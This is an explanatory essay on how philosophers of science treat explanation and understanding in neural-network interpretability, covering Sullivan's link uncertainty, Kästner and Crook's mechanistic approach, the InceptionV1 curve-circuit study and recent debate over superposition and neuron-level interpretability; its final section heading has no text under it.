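# Philosophers of science on explanation and understanding in AI interpretability

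## What are explanation and understanding, and what in a neural network calls for them?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its researchers say they want to explain and understand these networks. Philosophers of science have debated what both words mean since the 1940s, and some have recently begun writing about neural networks. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they do not know. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that researchers should explain networks the way biologists explain organisms. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), define what it means for an explanation to match a network's own workings,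 and conjecture that people can understand such explanations.

### How a network computes

A neural network is a large mathematical function that a computer evaluates in stages. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), pass through a series of layers, and come out as an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Each layer consists of simple units, also known as neurons. A unit takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias, $b$), and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function $f$, the activation function:

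$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Suppose a unit has two inputs, 0.5 and 1, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.3. The weighted sum plus the bias is (0.5 × 2) + (1 × −1) + 0.3 = 0.3. One common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's output, called its activation, is also 0.3. This number is then an input to the next layer. Other designs add further operations, but none is much harder than this. Networks are hard to follow because they have so many weights. One with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions, and large language models have far more.

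Engineers choose the number of layers, the number of units and the activation function, but training sets the weights, which usually start out random. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network does well on its training examples and, if training has succeeded, on new ones too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as grown rather than built, and nobody writes down a method for telling a dog from a wolf at any point in this process.

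The builders of a neural network can read every weight, compute the output for any input and repeat any experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will. Yet the builders typically cannot say how the network does its task. Joel Dudley, who helped build a network that predicts diseases from medical records, said of such models, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan takes this to mean that Dudley's team knew the training procedure well enough to build and improve the model, but did not know the finer steps by which the finished model reaches a prediction.

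Philosophers call such a system opaque. A system is opaque to a person, for a given purpose, when that person does not know the elements of the system that matter for that purpose. An engineer who only has to copy a network to another machine needs its weights and has them, so the network is not opaque to the engineer for that job. It is opaque to a doctor who wants to know whether its forecast depends on the patient's age, and seeing the weights would not help.

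### Features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and how they interact. It is not obvious what these parts are. Single units are the natural candidates, and early work on image classifiers suggested that some units respond to one visual attribute, such as red or a vertical edge. In larger networks, units often don't correspond to single attributes. According to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, many researchers now suppose that networks represent attributes "in superposition", meaning that each attribute corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

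These attributes are usually called "features", but Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use the word for both the pattern inside the network and the property of the input that the pattern represents. It is clearest to use the word only for the property (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge, a positive tone) and to say that a pattern represents it. A circuit is a connected part of a trained network that carries out an identifiable function. In an invented example, patterns that represent dark curves and patterns that represent spokes might feed a later pattern that represents wheels. Those patterns and the weights between them would form a wheel-detecting circuit.

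A pattern may be active whenever wheels appear without the network using it. Researchers therefore intervene on the network and observe what changes. They can switch a component off (ablation), replace its activation with one recorded on a different input (patching), or add a pattern to the activations to push the output in a particular direction (steering). If the network stops recognising cars when the wheel circuit is switched off, but still recognises dogs as well as before, that is evidence that the circuit contributes to recognising cars.

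### Laws, causes and mechanisms

Whether a finding like that explains anything depends on what an explanation is. The modern discussion starts with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which treats explanation as a kind of derivation. Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then climbs. This happens because the glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does. The explanation logically derives the drop and the rise from particular conditions (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) and general laws about heat and expansion. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the derivation be valid and depend on the laws, and that its premises be testable and true. They concluded that explanation and prediction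 have the same form, since someone who had the premises beforehand could have predicted the event.

That account turned out to be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts two well-known counterexamples. In the first, one can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but this does not explain the height. In the second, one can derive that John Jones will not get pregnant from the premises that he is a man who regularly takes birth control pills and that men who do so do not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason he won't get pregnant.

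Neural networks are a clearer case of the same problem. The weights and the input can serve as the conditions, and the rules of the network's arithmetic as the laws, though the fit is loose because these rules are not laws of nature. Anyone with a computer can then derive the output for any photograph, in advance and without error, and still not understand why the network misclassified a husky as a wolf.

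One repair is to require that explanations cite causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out the account that the philosopher James Woodward gave in 2003. On this account, $C$ causes $E$ if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$ or the probability of $E$. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect $E$ only through $C$. An explanation of an outcome gives a causal relationship of this kind and the actual values of its variables, which lets us answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. A longer pole would have cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp would not change the length of the pole. Jones would not have become pregnant even if he had stopped taking the pills, so the pills do not explain why he didn't.

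The relationship need not hold everywhere, either. A spring's pull is proportional to how far someone stretches it until the spring breaks, and within that range the rule still explains the pull. This suits interpretability rather well, because ablation and patching are interventions in roughly Woodward's sense, and what they reveal about a circuit may hold for only some kinds of input.

Biologists usually want an explanation to describe a mechanism, which is more specific than a cause. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), give the example that when cells turn food into energy, they make at most three molecules of ATP (the cell's fuel) for each oxygen molecule they use. They argue that even if this limit is called a law, it only restates what needs explaining. The explanation is that the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in the chain of reactions that ends in water.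 They also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 containing both "protein synthesis" and "mechanism", but none containing both "protein synthesis" and "law".

They define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, the operations of those parts and the way they are organised. Their example is the heart. Its chambers contract and relax, its valves stop blood from flowing back, and it pumps only because these parts are in the right places and act at the right times. Each part may itself be a mechanism, and the heart is part of the circulatory system, so the explanation can continue at lower or higher levels. Mechanistic explanation in this sense is compatible with Woodward's account, and some of its defenders use his account to say what it means for one part to act on another. Williams and colleagues take this kind of explanation to be the ultimate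 goal of mechanistic interpretability.

### Ontic and epistemic explanation

The word "explain" is also ambiguous. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, points out that a neuroscientist might say either that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across a cell membrane explains the nerve impulse, or that a certain set of equations explains it. The ions produce the impulse whether or not anyone knows about them, while the equations only inform a reader. Craver, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, calls the first kind of explanation ontic and thinks it takes priority, because the quality of an explanatory text or lecture depends on it. If a lecturer told a class that nerve impulses come from black holes inside the cell, the students might follow every word and repeat it in the exam, but the lecture would still be a failure because cells contain no black holes.

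Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue for the epistemic conception, on which explaining is something people do with diagrams, equations and mental models. They point out that a mechanism is at work long before anyone uses it to explain anything, and that a mistaken mechanistic explanation cites a mechanism that does not exist in nature. Wright and van Eck (2018) defend the epistemic conception without compromise in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*. They quote Henk de Regt, a philosopher known for work on scientific understanding, who holds that all explanations, including Salmon's causal ones, are items of knowledge. Oleksowicz, in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, holds that science needs both ontic and epistemic standards.

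Wright and van Eck deny that this dispute is only about words. For neural networks, however, a looser contrast is more useful. It treats explanations as things people write down and distinguishes them by their purpose. An ontic explanation cites entities that actually operate in the system. An epistemic explanation aims to make the system intelligible to somebody, and may simplify or idealise to do so. For example, "It looks for pointed ears" may help a user guess what a classifier will do next even if nothing inside the classifier represents ears.

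An idealised explanation can still be faithful to what it explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens argues that a false assumption is harmless when it concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome. For example, a physics textbook treats a pendulum's string as weightless, and the reader learns that the string's weight hardly matters. Craver also allows that idealised models convey explanatory information, provided that they represent the right structures in the world. The ears are a different case because the user would take them to be what makes the difference to the outcome.

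### Understanding

Someone can memorise the thermometer explanation and have no idea what would happen in ice water, whereas someone who understands it can work out that the glass will cool and shrink first, so the mercury will rise briefly before it falls. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, holds that understanding why something happens requires both having a correct explanation and grasping it. He takes grasping to be roughly an ability to recognise instances of what the explanation mentions. By that standard, a person who reads that a network relies on some feature grasps this only to the extent that they can tell which inputs have the feature.

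Philosophers disagree about whether understanding needs its own theory. Khalifa argues in *EMU Defended* that it doesn't, because the theory of how people come to know explanations already covers everything philosophically important about scientific understanding. Even on this view, an unread explanation doesn't give anyone understanding, even if it is correct.

In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that to understand something is to have a compact representation of it, a "kernel", and to be able to generate from it whatever information one needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt this idea and give the example of a pendulum. A long table of its positions can be reduced to one equation and a starting point, and anybody who can use the equation can recover the table and extend it. Purely random data have no regularities to exploit, so nobody can compress them, and on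 this view there is nothing in them to understand. A zip file is smaller than the original but no easier to understand, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi count only compressions that help somebody to understand.

### Marr's three levels

A complete list of weights is no use as a kernel. To explain what would be, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on David Marr, a neuroscientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information. For a cash register, the computational level covers what it does and why that is the right thing to do. It adds prices, and addition is right because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier scans the goods. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents the prices and the steps by which it adds them, for instance as decimal digits, column by column, carrying the one. The implementation level covers the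 physical parts that carry out those steps, which are a chip in a modern register and cogwheels in an old one, and a mechanic could know the position of every cog without knowing that the machine adds.

In a network, the implementation level consists of multiplications by the weights, running on computer chips, and researchers know essentially everything about it. They don't know the algorithm, and often can't say precisely what the network is computing. They can't identify the algorithm from the outputs alone because, as Williams and colleagues note, many different algorithms can accomplish the same task. For example, a cash register that adds column by column prints the same bill as one that counts up a penny at a time.

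### Explaining a network and explaining with one

So far the thing to explain has been the network. But scientists mostly build networks to find out about something else, and Sullivan distinguishes explaining how a model works from using it to understand a phenomenon. For example, Dudley's network forecasts schizophrenia, among other illnesses, from a patient's medical records. Features, circuits and interventions are tools for explaining how the network gets from the records to the forecast. Why people with such records develop schizophrenia is a question about people, and the network is at best an instrument for investigating it.

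Sullivan's thesis is about using models to understand phenomena. Kästner and Crook, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, want to explain the network itself, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the field where it is applied is of secondary interest to them. Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the other. For example, Sullivan mentions a classifier that told dogs from wolves by the snow in the background of the pictures, a discovery that explained a good deal about the classifier but nothing about wolves.

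## Can scientists understand the world through a model they do not understand?

Many philosophers of science think that simple models give scientists more understanding than complicated ones, partly because scientists seem to need to know how a model works before they can learn from it. Deep Patient, Dudley's disease-forecasting network, is complicated and opaque. If those philosophers are right, researchers who use it are giving up understanding for accurate predictions. Sullivan disagrees. She holds that when people fail to understand a phenomenon through a network, the main reason is a lack of evidence connecting the network to the phenomenon, not the network's opacity.

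### Schelling's checkerboard

Her argument starts from a model that anyone can run by hand. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and left some squares empty to represent vacant houses. Each person wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be of their own type, and a coin with fewer matching neighbours moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore needs at least three that match. The moves continue until every coin has enough matching neighbours. By then the board is segregated, although the rule requires only a minority of each coin's neighbours to match.

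This is a how-possibly explanation. It describes how segregation could come about, without evidence that real segregation comes about that way. When Schelling published the model, nobody had shown that such preferences drive people's moves in real cities. About twenty years later, the geographer William Clark tested the idea and found limited evidence that they do. His findings reduced what Sullivan calls "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence supporting the link between a model and the phenomenon, although the model had not changed and people understood its rules no better than before. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have explained none of it. The evidence doesn't make the model redundant, because the model still shows why a population with these preferences is likely to become segregated.

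### Black boxes and their levels

Schelling's rules are easy to follow, so his model alone is not evidence that opacity is harmless. Sullivan therefore asks how much people need to know about a model, and her simplest example is the factorial. The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A recursive program computes this as 4 times the factorial of 3, the factorial of 3 as 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on. It stores the multiplications until it reaches 1, then carries them out. An iterative program keeps a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24. If a climate model needs factorials, a scientist can use it to explain the climate without knowing which program it contains, because both give the same answers. Sullivan calls this an implementation black box because the scientist knows what a step does but not how the computer carries it out. The difference would matter to an engineer who needed to track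 the state of the calculation at every moment, since only the iterative program allows that.

Black boxes come at different levels. At the lowest level in Schelling's case, people don't know the programming language, or even whether there is a computer. At a higher level, they don't know the order in which the coins move, but that order changes from run to run, and nobody has to follow a particular coin to see why the board ends up segregated. At the highest level, people know only the inputs and outputs. Someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out would have no reason to connect segregation with preferences. Sullivan grants that understanding largely fails here, unless people already know the function from elsewhere, as they do with factorials.

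Sullivan places neural networks below this highest level. Their builders know how they trained the networks, test them on new cases, and can find out roughly what a trained network relies on. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the classification, which can help reveal that a tank classifier actually relies on the time of day. Many of the network's steps remain unknown, but she thinks this high-level knowledge is enough to make it possible to understand the phenomenon.

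### Three networks

If opacity is not the main obstacle, equally opaque networks could differ in how much they help people understand. Sullivan gives three examples. One is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of over 700,000 patients. They analysed its predictions of 78 conditions for 76,214 of these patients, and accuracy rose by 15%. But the network had trouble with diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests doesn't single out the people who will develop it. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than what makes people ill. Sullivan concludes that it provides how-possibly explanations and hypotheses for clinical trials or long-term studies, but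 can't yet explain why anyone develops a disease.

In the second example, Esteva and colleagues (2017) trained a network to tell melanomas from healthy moles in photographs, and reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Link uncertainty is low here because doctors have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Sullivan thinks doctors can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, and to explain this to patients. Most of the training images showed white skin, so this holds mainly for patients with white skin.

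Wang and Kosinski (2018) used roughly the same method to classify people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, the network could tell which one was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. This measure, called AUC, is not the percentage of individuals the network would label correctly. They took the result to support the theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure before birth to hormones called androgens. The theory predicts that gay people have gender-atypical faces. But many of the features the network picked up were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and other scientific evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan therefore judges the link uncertainty to be vast, and denies that the network helps anyone understand where sexual orientation comes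 from.

These examples make a good case that the link matters. But as Räz and Beisbart also point out, they can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity is supposed to be the same in all three. If three plants grow in the same poor soil and the one with the most water grows tallest, the soil may still have stunted all of them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which discusses what linguists can learn from neural networks, says it is debated whether a better link is enough. It cites Räz and Beisbart for the stricter view that scientists also need some understanding of the network itself.

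The examples differ in difficulty as well as in their links. Dermatologists could already explain why a mole needs a biopsy, whereas the causes of schizophrenia and of sexual orientation are much harder to explain. Doctors may understand skin cancer because of what they knew before, with little help from the network. Sullivan anticipates this objection and replies that the network can discover new visual patterns for researchers to investigate, but they can't investigate a pattern until they find out what it is. Her criticism of the orientation classifier likewise depends partly on knowing something about the network, namely that it picks up on grooming.

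A better test would compare models that have the same data and purpose but differ in opacity. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, discusses a case that comes close. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that the others could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. A more readable, rule-based model trained on the same data classed patients with asthma as having a very low risk of death. These patients had survived because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same thing, and did not use it. Sullivan reasonably attributes the failure to link uncertainty, since the records did not show what would happen to these patients at home. But researchers found the weak link by reading a transparent model, so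 opacity mattered at least for discovering the problem.

### Knowing what a network has learned

Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. Their example is a network that classifies handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$. A short rule gives the factorial of any number, but nobody has a short rule for identifying which of these images show a 7. They think the comparison with Schelling fails too, because he chose his model's rules and could state them in a sentence, while a network's rules come from training and are too complicated to reason with.

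In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), Sullivan distinguishes an algorithm's goal, which people must know, from how the algorithm achieves it, which they often needn't know. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Schelling's checkerboard is a possible explanation of segregation because of its rule that coins move when too few neighbours match, not because its goal is to simulate a neighbourhood. Knowing that Deep Patient's goal is to forecast disease is less informative than knowing that rule. People who knew only the goal, inputs and outputs would be close to the highest level of black box, so much depends on what saliency maps and similar methods can add.

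Räz and Beisbart think saliency maps add little understanding. A saliency map shows how small changes to one image would affect the output, and the map for a very similar image may look quite different. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether such methods depend on a network's weights by applying them to networks with scrambled weights, and some widely used methods failed. A map can still reveal a bad classifier, such as one that identifies wolves by the snow behind them, but a map that looks sensible doesn't show that the classifier is sound.

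Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, argue that researchers can understand a phenomenon better by analysing a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output. They agree that some details are irrelevant, like the colour of a map's ink. Other details are like the map's layout, which can matter to what people want to know. Sullivan answers that relevance always depends on what someone is trying to understand. A subway map has to show the right connections, but passengers don't need to know how a computer worked them out. But for someone studying how software fails in use, even the programming language matters.

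Still, her answer brings the two sides closer. She accepts that knowing which features of the input are important to a network can help reduce link uncertainty. She also agrees with Shech and Tamir that if several interpretability methods pick out the same features, scientists need to know less about the rest of the network. The two sides still disagree about how much scientists need to know and whether current methods can provide that knowledge. Both answers will vary from network to network.

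### Weak and strong understanding

Even if scientists knew which features a network uses, they might still not understand the phenomenon. Räz and Beisbart find three achievements in Sullivan's examples: accurate predictions, how-possibly explanations and leads for further research. They accept that these give understanding in a weak sense, such as knowing more about a subject and how things in it are connected. In a stronger sense, understanding why something happens means having something close to a correct explanation of it, and they hold that the opacity of networks limits this kind of understanding.

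Räz and Beisbart argue, in part, that nobody fully understood why neural networks do well on new examples. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of training images and found that networks could memorise them. The same kinds of network do well on new images when trained on correct labels, and existing theory couldn't explain the difference. Räz and Beisbart infer that some networks may succeed for the wrong reasons, and they suggest that a mathematical guarantee of good performance would make this less likely. The pneumonia case suggests that such a guarantee would not be enough. These guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and new patients with asthma at the same hospitals would also have survived. It would have been more useful to know that the network treated asthma as a good sign.

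Their argument is stronger for Deep Patient. Sullivan says that the model explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, but this explanation doesn't identify a possible cause of schizophrenia the way Schelling identified one for segregation. Other networks do better by this standard. Some linguists hold that children couldn't learn certain grammatical constructions from the little speech they hear without innate knowledge of grammar. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, experiments with language models can challenge such claims by showing how learning from limited examples might be possible, even if children learn differently.

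Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also thinks that Sullivan overstates how much networks explain, and proposes treating them as phenomenological models, which describe observations without deriving them from a theory. For example, Johann Balmer's 1885 formula closely fitted the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light almost three decades before Niels Bohr explained them with a theory of the atom. *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) traces the idea of phenomenological models through several philosophers, including Alisa Bokulich, who regards such models as useful for prediction but not for explanation.

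On this view, Deep Patient has nearly the opposite problem from Schelling's checkerboard, which described a mechanism without evidence that it operated in real cities. Deep Patient's builders had evidence from hundreds of thousands of real patients but no mechanism to explain it. Jensen calls this problem "mechanism uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the causes behind the correlations that a network finds. The term describes Deep Patient better than Sullivan's "link uncertainty", which does not distinguish whether a correlation holds among real patients from why it holds. It also supports Sullivan's advice to look outside the network, since whatever causes schizophrenia is in patients and their surroundings.

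Shech and Tamir suggest that networks help people understand relationships between features in the data, but that it is inappropriate to expect causal explanations from them. Sullivan replies that scientists use these relationships as a means to a further end. She thinks the network by itself provides only a hypothesis about the disease, which can become an explanation once other research supports it.

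### Where interpretability comes in

Sullivan grants that black boxes can prevent people from understanding how a model works, which is what interpretability researchers want to know.

Sullivan's later papers still emphasize outside evidence but give a larger role to methods for looking inside a network. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, she describes an "internal" problem of opacity alongside the external one. To compare a network with the world, researchers need to extract claims from it about what would change its output, such as that it would not have classified a mole as melanoma without a certain visual pattern. They then have to verify that these claims match how the network works. She requires more transparency when a mistake could do more harm. She asks for especially strong evidence for the orientation classifier because people have used theories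 about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics.

Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets*, compares networks with highly idealised models such as Schelling's. She argues that a network need not resemble what it represents, as long as people can translate facts about the network into true claims about the world, much as they can learn what someone looks like from a photograph with inverted colours. For the melanoma network, an interpretability method has to turn the weights into features that people understand, and researchers then have to connect those features with real moles. She allows that opacity may become a problem if nobody knows the right translation. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) questions whether generic networks represent anything in this sense, because scientists don't usually do the interpretive work that would make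 them representations. It allows that networks whose architecture has a basis in theory may do so.

So even on Sullivan's view, interpretability can help scientists understand the world, as Kästner and Crook also hope. If researchers found that Deep Patient's forecasts of schizophrenia depended on a particular sequence of prescriptions, psychiatrists would have a hypothesis that they could not have got from the forecasts alone, though they would still have to test it on patients.

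## Can a neural network be explained the way biologists explain an organism?

Methods for finding out what a network like Deep Patient relies on usually answer one narrow question each. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that these answers, even taken together, don't explain how a network works as a whole. They want researchers to study trained networks the way biologists study organisms.

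### One method at a time

Kästner and Crook criticize explainable AI, the wider field that develops methods for making AI systems understandable. One well-known method, LIME, explains a single decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, by fitting a simple model that shows which features of the input counted most. Other methods calculate what the applicant would have had to change to get the loan. Kästner and Crook call the field's strategy "divide and conquer". Researchers develop many methods, distinguish the situations in which somebody needs an explanation, and match methods to situations. This works for some purposes. LIME, for example, has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But neither kind of method describes what happens between input and output, so neither helps much to predict how the network will handle unfamiliar inputs.

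Their example is CLIP, a network that learned to predict which text accompanied which image on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would correctly pick out the label, but it wouldn't explain why the label mattered more than the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knew about these neurons could predict that written labels would make CLIP misclassify other pictures too. An airport weapons scanner could have a similar weakness, and there are far too many possible images to test them all.

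Some methods, called "global", describe a whole model rather than a single decision. A partial dependence plot, for example, might show how a predicted risk of disease changes on average with the patient's age. The plot covers every patient but shows nothing inside the network. Kästner and Crook want a "holistic" explanation, which would capture the network's entire functional structure: which parts it has, what each does and how they work together. They think that no existing method comes close, and that developing such an explanation will take a coordinated research programme.

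### The curve circuit

Kästner and Crook think biology is a better model than engineering for explaining neural networks, because a network's parts acquire their roles in training. An engineer can explain a bridge from its plans, but the plans of a neural network specify only its layers and units. Kästner and Crook borrow three procedures from biology. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler tasks, localisation assigns each task to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned.

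They illustrate all three with a study in the online journal *Distill*, in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues investigated how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each of its filters is a small grid of weights that slides across the image, so it can detect the same pattern at every position.

The researchers first generated, for each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. They used these images to label the neurons and sort them into families, such as detectors for lines, colour contrasts and curves. Then they followed the connections from the curve detectors back towards the input. The earliest neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these edges into rough lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. Many of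 the neurons differ only in the angle they detect, so researchers who understand one largely understand the others. The whole circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

A computer-generated image made to excite a neuron may be misleading, so the researchers also checked that the curve detectors respond to curves in ordinary photographs. The neurons might still have been detecting a limited set of curved objects, such as wheels and the rims of cups, rather than curves in general. To test this, the researchers made artificial images in which they varied the colour and fill of the curves, and the neurons responded regardless.

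Finally, one of them built the circuit by hand, setting the weights to follow the algorithm they thought they had found. The hand-built circuit responded to the same images very much like the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the results and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. They think mechanistic interpretability differs from divide and conquer because it can provide such tests.

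The reconstruction shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves in much the way InceptionV1 does. By itself, it wouldn't show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, since different algorithms can give the same results, as with the two cash registers. The evidence about which algorithm InceptionV1 uses comes from the connections the researchers had already traced. The test is severe because the two kinds of evidence agree.

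Much other work in the field has not passed a test like this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A method that finds an explanation whether or not there is anything to explain can't test a hypothesis severely. They recommend comparing each finding with explicit alternatives.

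The curve circuit is also far from a holistic explanation. It covers one task in the early layers of a network with millions of parameters, and Kästner and Crook present it as a proof of principle.

### Size and the unexplained brain

Kästner and Crook consider the objection that large models are too complex for this kind of explanation. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, too many to examine one by one. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, as the curve detectors do at different angles. Researchers can also automate some of the work, and for many purposes they don't need to explain a network down to its individual weights.

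Progress on this has been mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes automated methods that extract millions of features from a language model. But most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas a deceptive answer may span hundreds of tokens. Training one of the tools used to trace circuits can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, even for a model of nine billion parameters.

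A critic might also say that biology is a poor model to follow, since neuroscientists can't explain the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook answer that networks are easier to study, because researchers have complete access to them and can design future ones to be easier to explain. This access is an advantage, and the curve study depended on it. Neuroscientists can't measure the strength of every connection in a visual cortex, or rebuild part of it by hand and compare the copy with the original.

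Physics could also be a model for explaining neural networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect mechanistic interpretability to become the biology of neural networks, alongside a physics they call "learning mechanics". Learning mechanics would use mathematical laws to predict overall properties of training, such as how performance improves with size, without describing individual circuits.

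### Do networks come apart into parts?

Decomposition works only if different parts of a network do different jobs. Critics doubt that they do, because each job is distributed over many neurons. Kästner and Crook reply that the relevant parts may be circuits or patterns of activity rather than the neurons and layers that engineers specified. They think that networks can be decomposable to different degrees, and that researchers can find out how far a network can be decomposed only by trying.

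At the time, single neurons looked like poor candidates for a network's parts. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents features as overlapping patterns across its neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate these patterns, and studied the resulting features instead of the neurons.

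In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the curve study, withdrew much of the case for this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that early researchers, Cammarata included, misread the evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in the models of the time were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

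Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and network designs. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Neurons that seem to have unrelated functions often started with one function and gained related ones. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one function, as Cammarata acknowledges, and someone who saw only the end of this process might have counted two.

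Other studies support the general direction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for preferring the features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Bible, but it adds the name "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

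Individual neurons can have intelligible functions even when a model relies on many of them at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, report that neurons are sparse, meaning that a small share of them matters at any moment. They measured this in one model, whereas inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found four model families in which the share falls as models grow but the number of neurons that matter rises. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged, and the largest needs about 286,000.

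So networks seem to divide into parts more neatly than Kästner and Crook assumed, but into a great many of them. This helps mechanistic explanation by making the parts easier to identify, but most of the work on how they are organised remains to be done. A list of 286,000 clearly labelled neurons would be more like an inventory of the cells in a heart than an explanation of how it pumps.

### Are there causes in a network?

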